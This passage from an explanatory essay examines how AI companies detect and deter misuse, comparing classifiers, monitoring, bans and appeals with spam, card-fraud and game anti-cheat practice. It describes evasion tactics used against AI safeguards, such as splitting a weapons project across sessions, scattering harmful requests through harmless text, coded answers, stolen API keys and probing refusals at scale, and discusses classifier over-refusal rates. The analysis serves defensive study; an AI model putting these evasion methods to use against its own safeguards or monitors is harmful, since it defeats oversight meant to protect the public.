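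The calculation is less favourable if spammers hijack other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton considered a million hijacked machines, a plausible number in 2004. To hold spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 250 messages a day, or nearly six minutes of computing per message. They checked these limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider and found that 0.6% to 1.6% sent more than the scheme would allow. Many people also turn on their computers shortly before sending email, and when usage is measured by the hour, the scheme would obstruct 5% to 13% of customers.

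Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable, according to an article on the internet-industry site CircleID. The article also describes a fix proposed by the researchers Camp and Liu, which combines the puzzles with sender reputation. More than 95% of machines that suddenly start sending email are sending spam, so a defender can require more work from newcomers and much less from senders with a good record. This makes the scheme practical for most honest people, but it brings back the problem of knowing who the sender is.

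The same weakness would affect any plan to deter AI misuse by charging more for each request. Criminals already use models through stolen API keys, the secret codes that give a customer's software access to a model and identify the account to bill. The key's owner would pay the higher price.

### Can monitoring replace a robust model?

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the best-known argument for relying on detection against even the worst misuse. Researchers had made slow progress against jailbreaks for a decade, but Redwood argued that a company could still manage catastrophic misuse because the attackers would need so many answers.

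In its main scenario, a small group without top experts wants to build a biological weapon and needs the equivalent of many hours of advice, spread over hundreds or thousands of queries. The company removes virology and similar subjects from its main model's training data. Users who need biology get a separate model, which several other models monitor, and human reviewers read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. An attacker has to get past both the biology model and the models monitoring it, with little chance to practise before being banned and perhaps investigated by the police.

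Suppose this system has only a 5% chance of catching each query from a competent attacker, and the attacker needs 100 queries. Even if the model answers every one, the chance of finishing undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This is the earlier formula with s set to 1.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If 200 groups tried, about one would get through. Redwood proposed watching for large numbers of attempts and responding, for instance by closing the biology service or greatly strengthening the checks if more than three FBI investigations into such attempts were open at once. An attacker who needed only ten queries would have a 60% chance of escaping detection. Redwood doubted that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but recognised that its case might depend on this. If attackers could return after each ban, 100 queries would use up only about five accounts,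 so the argument depends on identity checks as much as on good monitoring.

Critics focused on the number of queries. One objection was that a model better than any human expert might help someone make real headway on a weapon in a handful of answers. States would also want to attack such a model, though they have little reason to attack one no better than the experts they can hire. The reply was that AI this capable might arrive only after AI had transformed the world in other ways, and that people could screen every request to a specialised biology model. Another critic pointed out that students with honest projects that look suspicious would leave a company that kept banning them, perhaps for a competitor with weaker safeguards.

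The first objection is now stronger. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that it can no longer be sure its current models are unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. Its 2025 models were clearly below that level. Nobody has shown publicly how many answers a capable attacker would now need, so it seems unwise to depend on the number being large.

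Redwood was less worried about cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so it expected a model mainly to make their work cheaper. It suggested that a company might keep the damage below $100 million by keeping criminal queries under 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. That average is now doubtful because models can run much of an attack themselves.

### What AI companies block and what they investigate

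AI companies mostly reserve real-time blocking for subjects where a few answers could do great harm. The OpenAI classifier described earlier flags biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic blocks requests for help building more dangerous pathogens, and on Fable 5 it also restricts a wide range of biology that has both honest and harmful uses. It recently added classifiers that block work on high-yield explosives and other weapons.

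Anthropic relies more on investigating and banning accounts when the misuse is propaganda, surveillance or scams. Claude does refuse some requests. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to a version that cited anonymous sources.

This division of labour looks sensible for propaganda, because a campaign needs a lot of material and then an audience, and Anthropic can often see the material while the campaign is still being built. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of the articles the investigators found had attracted little attention by the time Anthropic banned the agency. Detection was less effective against staff of Russian state media,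 who already had broadcasters and news channels to carry what they wrote. Banning one account also achieves little by itself. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, so Anthropic built detectors for his way of working.

It is harder to decide whether to block computer intrusions or detect them afterwards. They take many steps, which favours detection, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. But attackers can complete those steps quickly. In one case in the September report, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban the next morning would have been too late.

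Stolen keys also make identification harder. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. He broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Replacing the keys can't make those opinions private again. Game companies have a milder form of the identification problem. Chavez reports that Riot eventually reverses 4% of *Valorant* cheating bans because somebody had stolen the account.

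The most worrying weapons case involved a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but missed others, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work so that no single session revealed it. Splitting the work makes each piece look innocent, which lowers the chance of detection per attempt. In the earlier example, if that chance falls from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of ten successes before a ban rises from 0.08% to 38%. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

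In one of the biology cases, blocking held up better than banning. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator reacted to the block by sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. In another case, classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks provided mostly clerical help.

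Blocking also had gaps. A customer of another covert reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the research had legitimate uses and focused on weakening the virus. They also let through most of two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep known weapons of mass casualty away from novices. Anthropic doesn't allege that any of these scientists meant harm, and a classifier that has only the text of a request can't determine whether they did.

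The report can't show how often detection works, because Anthropic chose the most notable of the cases it found. Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that classifiers need to work alongside identity checks, records that investigators can go back to, and special access for verified researchers.

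## Setting alarm thresholds when almost every user is honest

Suppose an AI company handles a million conversations, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 abusive conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged conversations are abusive.

The detector rarely makes a mistake, but harmless conversations outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to one. The share of all cases that is abusive is called the base rate, and here it is 0.01%. The share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate, and the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive is its precision. If b is the base rate, r the share of abusive cases the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then:

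precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Catching the one abusive conversation it missed would hardly change the detector's precision, but halving the false positive rate would raise precision to about 17%. The false positive rate has to fall to about 0.01%, the same as the base rate, for half of the alarms to be real. Precision also falls as a defence succeeds. If most abusers give up and only ten abusive conversations remain, about 1% of the alarms are real.

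Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe a system that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about nine of every 100 records it flags are fraudulent. They conclude that statistics alone can seldom establish fraud, and that a high score is a reason to investigate further.

### What each mistake costs

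Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on what the company does with the alarms. Suppose a request has a probability p of being abusive. Letting an abusive request through costs L, and refusing an honest one costs C. Refusing is the cheaper choice on average if:

p > C / (L + C)

If the merchant selling $80 shoes buys them for $50 wholesale and pays a $20 fee for each chargeback, approving a thief's order costs the merchant $70, while refusing an honest customer costs $30 in lost profit. The merchant should therefore refuse orders that are more than 30% likely to be fraudulent. If a refused honest customer never comes back, and would have brought in another $100 of profit, the threshold rises to 65%.

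In the million-conversation example, blocking every flagged conversation wrongly refuses about ten honest users for every abuser it stops. That is worthwhile if missing an abuser does more than ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, which is plausible for pathogens but not for spam. Banning all 1,099 flagged users would be much harder to justify, because losing an account hurts an honest user far more than losing one answer.

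Card companies can estimate both costs in money, though they know much less about false declines than about fraud. Chargebacks reveal much of the fraud, but an honest customer whose payment is declined may just use another card. Estimates of the cost of false declines therefore vary widely. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts it at $213 billion worldwide in 2025, while PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Report False Declines Cost Them Sales* gives $50 billion in lost revenue. Nearly half of the merchants in the PYMNTS article thought they declined "up to 5%" of legitimate orders, which could mean almost none.

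According to Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, about one consumer in 15 had a legitimate payment refused on suspicion of fraud in 2017. Because most people make many payments a year, the share of payments refused was probably much smaller. But even a small share matters when fraud is rare. If 0.2% of orders are fraudulent, a merchant that wrongly refuses 1% of honest orders turns away about five honest orders for every fraudulent one it receives.

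### Fitting the alarms to the reviewers

At five minutes each, 1,099 alarms would take reviewers about 92 hours. A company with less reviewer time has to choose which alarms to check. Bolton and Hand recommend giving every record a suspicion score and investigating the records whose scores are highest or have suddenly increased.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2017 paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, written with a payment company, describes how this works in more detail. After basic checks on the card, simple rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent. These rules have to run in milliseconds and make very few mistakes, so investigators write them narrowly. All other payments go through. The system then compares each one with the cardholder's past spending and scores it, using both hand-written rules and a trained classifier. For example, a rule might give a payment a score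 of 0.95 if the card was used on two continents within an hour. Investigators phone the cardholders whose payments score highest and block any card they find a thief has used.

In this approach, the threshold depends on the staff available. If investigators can check k cards a day, they check the k riskiest. The team measures a detector by its precision, the share of those k cards that turn out to be fraudulent. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones, precision is 40%. No detector could have scored above 50% that day, so the team also reports the result as 80% of the possible maximum.

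The paper criticises methods that train a classifier only to minimise money lost to fraud. Because a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, such a classifier raises many false alarms, and investigators may start ignoring alerts altogether. The threshold formula has the same weakness unless C includes the reviewers' time.

A company that checks only the riskiest cases also won't learn what its detector misses. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on investigating card fraud, real alert systems also send investigators some transactions chosen at random. The paper proposes using language models to investigate alerts, which would let a company check more of them. AI companies could use both methods, although random checks would find few abusers. If 0.01% of conversations were abusive, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 random conversations to find one.

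Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count cards instead of payments, because investigators look at all of a card's recent payments together. AI companies can also combine alarms from the same account. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. An honest user who has 100 conversations has almost a 10% chance of at least one alarm, but only about one chance in 6,500 of three or more. An abuser who has 100 conversations, each with a 5% chance of detection, has an 88% chance of three or more alarms. Waiting for a third alarm protects nearly all honest users and still catches most abusers who persist.

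This calculation assumes that false alarms fall on users at random, but a virologist whose work triggers one on Monday will probably trigger another on Tuesday. Waiting for more alarms also does not stop an attacker who needs only one answer.

### Asking for more proof

A payment company can also ask for more evidence when a payment looks doubtful. It approves payments with low fraud scores, refuses those with very high scores and asks shoppers in the middle to prove who they are, for instance with a code sent to the cardholder's phone. A false alarm then delays an honest shopper by half a minute instead of blocking the purchase. In a survey for the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), about four in ten merchants said they used strong customer authentication, which requires this kind of extra proof.

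The check is useful because most thieves have the card number but not the phone. Suppose the 1,099 alarms are card payments, and 95% of honest shoppers pass the check but only 10% of thieves do. About 50 honest shoppers and 89 thieves fail. If the company refuses only those who fail, 64% of the people it refuses are thieves, compared with 9% if it refused everyone who set off an alarm. Among those who pass, only about 1% are thieves.

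Companies can also vary the threshold by customer. Datos Insights argues that a bank should not treat a long-standing customer's Netflix payment like a first payment to an unknown merchant. The same suspicious detail is less likely to indicate fraud where fraud is rarer. OpenAI follows similar reasoning in treating higher-risk accounts more strictly.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

If a second detector were as good as the one in the first example and made unrelated mistakes, running it on the 1,099 alarms would leave 98 real alarms and one false one. The second detector could be slow and expensive, since it would examine only about 0.1% of the conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have moved towards this design, and the company has published unusually detailed results for them.

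*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write thousands of example requests and answers. The team added translations, paraphrases and known types of jailbreak, then trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

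Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier, and about 183 took an active part. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak and paid out $95,000. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

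But that version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, so no company could have deployed it. The team then built a more practical version by describing more kinds of harmless content and resetting the thresholds. It first limited how many harmless requests the system could refuse, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, on one set of ordinary multi-turn conversations, the system could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point.

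The practical version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human attackers had faced only the early version, so their failure is little evidence of how well the practical version would resist them.

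*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to exploit the earlier design by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent on its own. The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run.

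To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one to examine all traffic and pass on about 10% of it. The smaller classifier's false alarms did little harm because they only triggered a second check, so the team could set its threshold low. It cost about a third as much per conversation as the larger classifier, but accounted for 77% of the total cost because it examined every conversation.

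The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, the probe would pass on about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500.

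The combination also caught more jailbreaks than the large classifier alone. Two conventional classifiers tended to score the same jailbreak attempts similarly, but the probe's scores differed more from the classifier's, so it caught some attempts that the classifier missed.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
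| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The attackers found 13 against the 2025 design, two against the exchange classifier, five against the pair of classifiers and one against the final version. The last three counts are so small that the differences among them could easily be luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks against the pair of classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

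The saving in computation is much more certain. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The paper compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% probably means that most refusals are mistakes. At that rate, a system refuses 500 of every million queries. If 100 of the million were abusive and the system caught them all, the other 400 refusals would fall on honest users. These mistakes are also unevenly spread among users. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless science questions than the conventional classifiers did.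 If one query in 100 were about chemistry or biology and all 500 refusals fell on those queries, the system would refuse 5% of them.

OpenAI's first check looks for sensitive topics instead of signs of harm, so an attacker has to disguise the subject as well as the intent. But it also passes on every honest biology question, which increases the second check's load.

### Buying a classifier or using a general model

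A company that builds a product on someone else's model and wants its own filter can buy a specialised one or ask a general-purpose language model whether each request is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared the two approaches with a test called BELLS, which contained 990 plain requests, classed as harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions.

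The general models did better. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, caught 80% of one kind and 86% of the other but wrongly flagged 19% of harmless requests, and it was actually an older general model with elaborate instructions. Two other products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, missed every plain request about weapons of mass destruction. They seemed to detect the style of known jailbreaks without identifying what the user wanted. The comparison is a little unfair to products built only to spot jailbreaks, but a customer using one as a general filter would have had almost no protection against plain harmful requests.

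Specialised products have since caught up with general models on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and also measured speed and cost. The best specialised filter for requests, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, took almost four times as long and caught 93.5%, which is not significantly different.

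General models were still better at detecting jailbreaks. The typical specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, while the typical general model flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations. These false alarms may matter less in real use, because few honest people write requests that look like jailbreaks, though some fiction writers do. Newer general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless imitations, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and caught about the same share of attacks.

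A detector's precision will look far better on the newer test than in service, because almost four-fifths of the test's plain requests are harmful, compared with 0.01% in the earlier example. The test also has only 300 plain harmless requests. A detector that flags none of them could still have a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. A buyer can get a better estimate by running the detector silently on a large sample of their own traffic, as Anthropic did.

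### When a student and an attacker ask the same question

BELLS-O leaves out borderline requests, which are the hardest to handle. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner may both ask why a certain compound is toxic. An identity check can separate a cardholder from a thief, but it doesn't separate the student from the poisoner, because both of them can prove who they are. If honest users and attackers pass a check equally often, precision stays at 9%. An attacker who is asked why they want to know can easily lie. Identity checks do make banned users easier to recognise, and some attackers may not want to give their names.

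Graded responses can still help if the company varies the answer by what information is requested instead of trying to identify the attacker. The constitution takes this approach. A student mostly needs to know why a compound is toxic, while a poisoner also needs to know how to make it, so the model can explain the toxicity to anyone but refuse all requests for synthesis instructions. This fails when an honest professional needs the same details as an attacker. For example, a vaccine researcher may need to grow the same virus that a terrorist wants.

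Another compromise is to send doubtful requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Fable 5. A student flagged by mistake still gets a useful answer, so a false alarm does less harm than if the request were refused. But a professional gets a worse tool, and the approach protects people only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help.

The company can also answer a borderline question and let it count slightly against the account. One question about toxicity is weak evidence of misuse, but a series that moves on to buying ingredients and avoiding detection is much stronger evidence. The student's questions are unlikely to develop that way, so this is fairer than refusing the first one. This approach works only if the attacker stays with one account and the first few answers are harmless enough to give away. On subjects where those answers would be too dangerous, the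 company has to refuse some honest researchers or give them verified access.

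## How fast to respond and how much to reveal

An attacker learns something from every visible block. If a cheat developer changes a few lines of code and the game still blocks the cheat, the developer knows the change wasn't enough and can try another straight away. The defender therefore has to decide how soon to act on a detection and how much of the reason to reveal.

Riot often waits before responding to cheating and explains little. Koskinas, the Riot developer who posts as mirageofpenguins, explains why in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, a January 2025 post written after cheating in *Valorant* rose during the company's holiday release freeze. When Riot blocks a cheating method outright, cheat makers can test variants until one gets through. So Riot hides and delays its response to make each attempt waste as much of their time as possible. Otherwise, he writes, "we'd quickly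 run out of tricks".

Suppose it takes an hour to change a cheat and test it. If the detector blocks cheats instantly, a team working around the clock can run 720 tests in 30 days. If bans arrive 14 days after the offence, the team waits two weeks for each result and can run only about two tests in that time. If each variant has a 1% chance of evading the detector, 720 tests will almost certainly find one that works, while two tests have only a 2% chance.

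The team can get round the delay by testing many variants at once on separate accounts. With 100 accounts at $5 each, it would spend $500 and have a 63% chance of finding a working variant in the first two weeks. A delay therefore protects a detector better when accounts are expensive. Varying the delay also helps, because an account that survives for two weeks may still be banned later.

Waiting 14 days to ban an account allows 14 days of abuse. In the earlier example, where an account earns $2 a day and costs $5 to replace, a fraudster banned after 14 days has $23 left after buying a new account, and so never has to stop. A long delay makes most sense when the abuse is tolerable, the account is worth something to its owner, and the detector would be hard to replace.

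Riot usually acts much sooner than that. In 2024, the median *Valorant* cheater completed six games before being banned. But Koskinas also mentions a monthly ban wave, in which Riot bans many cheaters at once, some time after detecting them. The wave targets players who use add-on hardware to read the game's memory. Sellers advertise this hardware as undetectable, and a full setup can cost more than $1,000.

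### Ban waves and a trap at Valve

Valve, which makes *Counter-Strike* and *Dota 2*, has delayed bans for much longer. The first version of its anti-cheat software, released in 2002, banned cheaters almost immediately. The second version, from 2005, silently flagged accounts and banned them days or weeks later. The fan-written Counter-Strike Wiki puts the delay at about three to four weeks. It says the delay gives a new cheat time to spread, so Valve can catch more of the players using it before anyone knows it can be detected.

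The wiki is a weak source for Valve's motives, but the bans certainly came in waves. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Bans Nearly 100,000 Cheaters Over Two Days* reports counts from SteamDB, an independent site that tracks public Steam profiles. Valve was banning 1,000 to 2,000 players a day in mid-July 2018, then banned 28,469 on July 18 and 61,479 on July 19. The count fell to just over a dozen in the days after. Electronic Arts also saved up detections before banning players in May 2026.

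A ban wave makes it harder for cheat developers to work out what went wrong. If a developer has released five versions in the past month and all the customers lose their accounts on the same day, the developer can't easily tell which version Valve detected, or how.

Valve also delayed bans to protect a trap for cheaters. PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap* explains that some *Dota 2* cheats worked by reading data that the game stores on the player's computer but doesn't show. Valve released an update that added a section of data that normal play would never read. It then recorded which accounts read that section and banned more than 40,000 of them on one day in February 2023.

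The trap would have stopped working as soon as cheat developers heard about it, so banning the first few accounts immediately would have let most of the other cheaters escape. It also produced unusually good evidence, because it detected something that honest play did not require, whereas most detectors look for behaviour that is only rare among honest players.

Valve uses delayed bans alongside a newer system called VAC Live. According to the gaming blog CSDelta, VAC Live removes cheaters from *Counter-Strike 2* in the middle of a match, though many players still encounter suspicious behaviour.

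### Keeping cheaters busy in *Call of Duty*

A defender can sometimes protect honest players during the delay. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes penalties that the game's security team applies to cheaters it has identified but wants to keep studying. "Disarm" takes away their weapons, and "Cloaking" makes honest players invisible to them. The team watches how the cheaters' software behaves, uses the data to detect other players with similar cheats, and then removes them.

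Another measure, "Hallucinations", adds decoy opponents that only the cheater can detect. Each decoy moves convincingly because it copies the movements of a real player in the match, and it supplies the data that a wallhack or aimbot looks for. The team can also place a hidden decoy near a player it only suspects of cheating. If the suspect's aim follows the decoy, which appears only in cheating software, the team has good evidence of cheating. This is particularly useful against people who use a wallhack discreetly and otherwise play like skilled players.

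The team dropped one measure, "Quicksand", which slowed cheaters down and sometimes scrambled their controls. It worked well against cheaters but distracted other players, who would suddenly meet an opponent moving very slowly.

The same report contains some evidence for telling people they have been caught. The team had announced that it could detect add-on devices that give players an unfair advantage, and that it would issue warnings and penalties. Use of the devices fell by 59% in two weeks. Of the users concerned, 57% didn't use a device again, while 43% tried to get round the policy. Some of the fall may be due to users switching to devices the team couldn't detect, and two weeks is a short period. Warnings probably work better on casual offenders than on people who sell cheats for a living. The announcement also prompted cheat makers to start work on new methods at once.

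### What thieves learn from a declined card

Someone who buys a batch of stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards still work. Thieves find out by making small purchases, a practice called card testing, and use the responses to sort the batch. An approval means the card is usable, "insufficient funds" means it is live but the thief should try a smaller amount, and "card reported stolen" means the thief can discard the number.

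A detailed message can also help a thief guess missing information. Suppose a thief has a card number but not the expiry date or three-digit security code. If the card expires within five years, there are 60 possible months and 1,000 possible codes. The thief might have to try up to 60,000 combinations if the checkout page reports only "declined". If the page reports which detail is wrong, the thief can find the date first and then the code, in at most 1,060 attempts.

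A merchant can show everyone the same vague message when a payment is declined, but this makes it harder for an honest customer who mistyped the expiry date to correct the mistake. The bank can help by sending the reason to the cardholder's phone, which the thief usually doesn't have. The bank can't delay its decision, though, because the shopper is waiting to hear whether the purchase went through.

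### Stopping a message without telling its sender

On a social network, the defender can act immediately and still leave the attacker uncertain. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how Facebook did this in 2011. It divides an attack into four phases. In "Attack", the attacker operates unnoticed. In "Detect", Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response. In "Defense", the response is working but the attacker hasn't realised. In "Mutate", the attacker has realised and is looking for a way round it. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

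Facebook lengthened "Defense" by disguising its responses. Phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords, could still see the messages they had sent from a suspected account, but the intended victims could not. The phisher might keep sending messages for some time without realising they were hidden. To lengthen "Mutate", Facebook based its detectors on things that were expensive to change. Rewording a message is easy, but sending it from a new internet address can mean renting a botnet.

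A careful attacker can send a message to another account they control and check whether it arrives. The paper calls these checks "canaries" and recommends interfering with them, which presumably means letting the test messages through while hiding the rest. It gives no figures for how much longer attackers took to adapt.

For the first two phases, Stein and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. Speed mattered at Facebook because attackers could use each hijacked account to hijack its owner's friends. Facebook could run some responses later in batches, but it had to judge many actions in under 50 milliseconds.

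### Cheating harder before the ban

Koskinas reports that Riot's fast bans are slowly driving cheaters towards "ragehacking". Cheaters know they will lose the account after a few games, so they stop trying to look honest and cheat as hard as they can. This is worse for their opponents than playing somebody who uses a wallhack sparingly. Riot refunds ranking points partly in response.

Blatant cheaters are easier to catch than discreet ones, and Riot often bans them based on how they play, without having to find the cheat program. Their total harm depends on whether being banned sooner outweighs the extra damage they do per game. For example, a discreet cheater who spoils one game in five and is banned after 45 games has spoiled nine. A blatant cheater who spoils every game and is banned after six has spoiled only six, but can do more damage per day by buying new accounts quickly.

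People who misuse AI could react similarly. An intruder who expects to lose an account within hours has reason to start with the most valuable target and run several automated attacks at once. Fast bans are still useful, but they may concentrate abuse in the period before the ban, when only blocking can stop it.

### Secret penalties and honest users

A defender that hides its reasons also makes its mistakes harder to correct. In its help page *I've been VAC banned*, Valve refuses to identify the software that caused a ban because this would help cheat developers. Players can't appeal either. Valve promises to remove incorrect bans after its own investigations, but it holds players responsible even if somebody else was using their account.

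Valve sometimes finds mistakes this way. In 2010 it banned about 12,000 owners of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* because Steam had changed one of the game's files while the game was running. It lifted the bans and gave each player a free game. A mistake that affects thousands of people at once attracts attention, but one player with an unusual computer setup would have much more trouble proving that a ban was wrong, especially without knowing what it was for.

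Valve advises other companies to be more open than it is. In *Anti-cheat and Game Bans*, it asks developers who sell games on Steam to warn players that an anti-cheat system exists and to explain clearly in the game why a banned player can't join. This advice is consistent with Valve's own practice if "you were cheating" counts as an explanation, but that explanation is little help to an innocent player.

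Hidden handicaps are even harder to contest, because players can't complain about a penalty they don't know about. *Call of Duty*'s team tries to limit the risk of penalising innocent players by reserving handicaps for verified cheaters, and doesn't impose them based on other players' reports alone.

### What an AI refusal gives away

An attacker learns immediately when an AI model refuses a request, and collecting this feedback takes far less effort than testing a game cheat. If each attempt takes ten seconds, a program can try 8,640 versions of a request in a day. Attackers who can query a defence repeatedly do much better than fixed tests suggest.

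AI companies can't copy Facebook's method exactly. Facebook could block a message without the sender noticing, because the message was meant for someone else. A person who asks a model for a recipe will notice if no answer comes. The closest equivalent of a *Call of Duty* decoy would be a convincing but false recipe. That might waste an attacker's time, but it could endanger an honest chemist whose request a classifier had flagged by mistake, and it would give everyone else a reason to distrust the model.

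A compromise is to withhold the harmful answer immediately but delay the penalty on the account and hide which signal triggered the block. The attacker learns that one request failed but not whether the company has noticed a pattern. Meanwhile, investigators have time to find linked accounts and work out what the attacker wants.

Delaying a ban is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose the safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, and the attacker makes 100 attempts a day. If the company waits 14 days before banning the account, the attacker makes 1,400 attempts and has a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. A ban after ten attempts would have kept that chance to 1%. For a subject where one answer can do great harm, two weeks of observation would remove most of the protection.

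The company can reduce this risk by quietly becoming stricter with the account. Once it strongly suspects somebody of seeking a pathogen, it could refuse everything they ask about dangerous biology, however they word it. They could then no longer learn from further refusals which wordings get past the ordinary classifier. OpenAI's stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts, described earlier, could have this effect. However, an attacker could detect the change by sending the same request from a fresh account. An honest biologist who was wrongly suspected wouldn't understand why their questions were being refused.

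Hiding which check caught a request is worthwhile for the same reason that a vague message is at checkout. If an attacker knows that a topic classifier caught the request, they can work on disguising the topic and leave everything else alone. If all the layers produce the same message, the attacker has to guess what to change. Timing can also reveal which check it was, if one takes a second and another takes ten.

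OpenAI's products vary in how much they reveal. Its guide for developers describes withholding the whole answer from a suspicious user while extra checks run, so the user sees none of it if it fails. By contrast, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an error may interrupt an answer partway through for customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data. An attacker can then see roughly how far the model got before something set off the check. The error code, "cyber_policy", also identifies the subject.

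OpenAI's notices to ordinary users have become less specific. In June 2026 it listed an older message that some versions still showed: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". This revealed the subject of the flags and that earlier conversations counted. The newer message is "This content can't be shown". OpenAI may have changed the wording to avoid alarming honest users rather than for secrecy. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an OpenAI help page from July 2026, stresses that a notice about extra checks doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

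If a request fails, the same page advises the user to narrow it, focus on defence or safety, and leave out unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures. This is sensible advice for an honest researcher. An attacker can use it too, though OpenAI warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

OpenAI delays some account penalties but warns the customer first, whereas offenders in a ban wave hear nothing until they are banned. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

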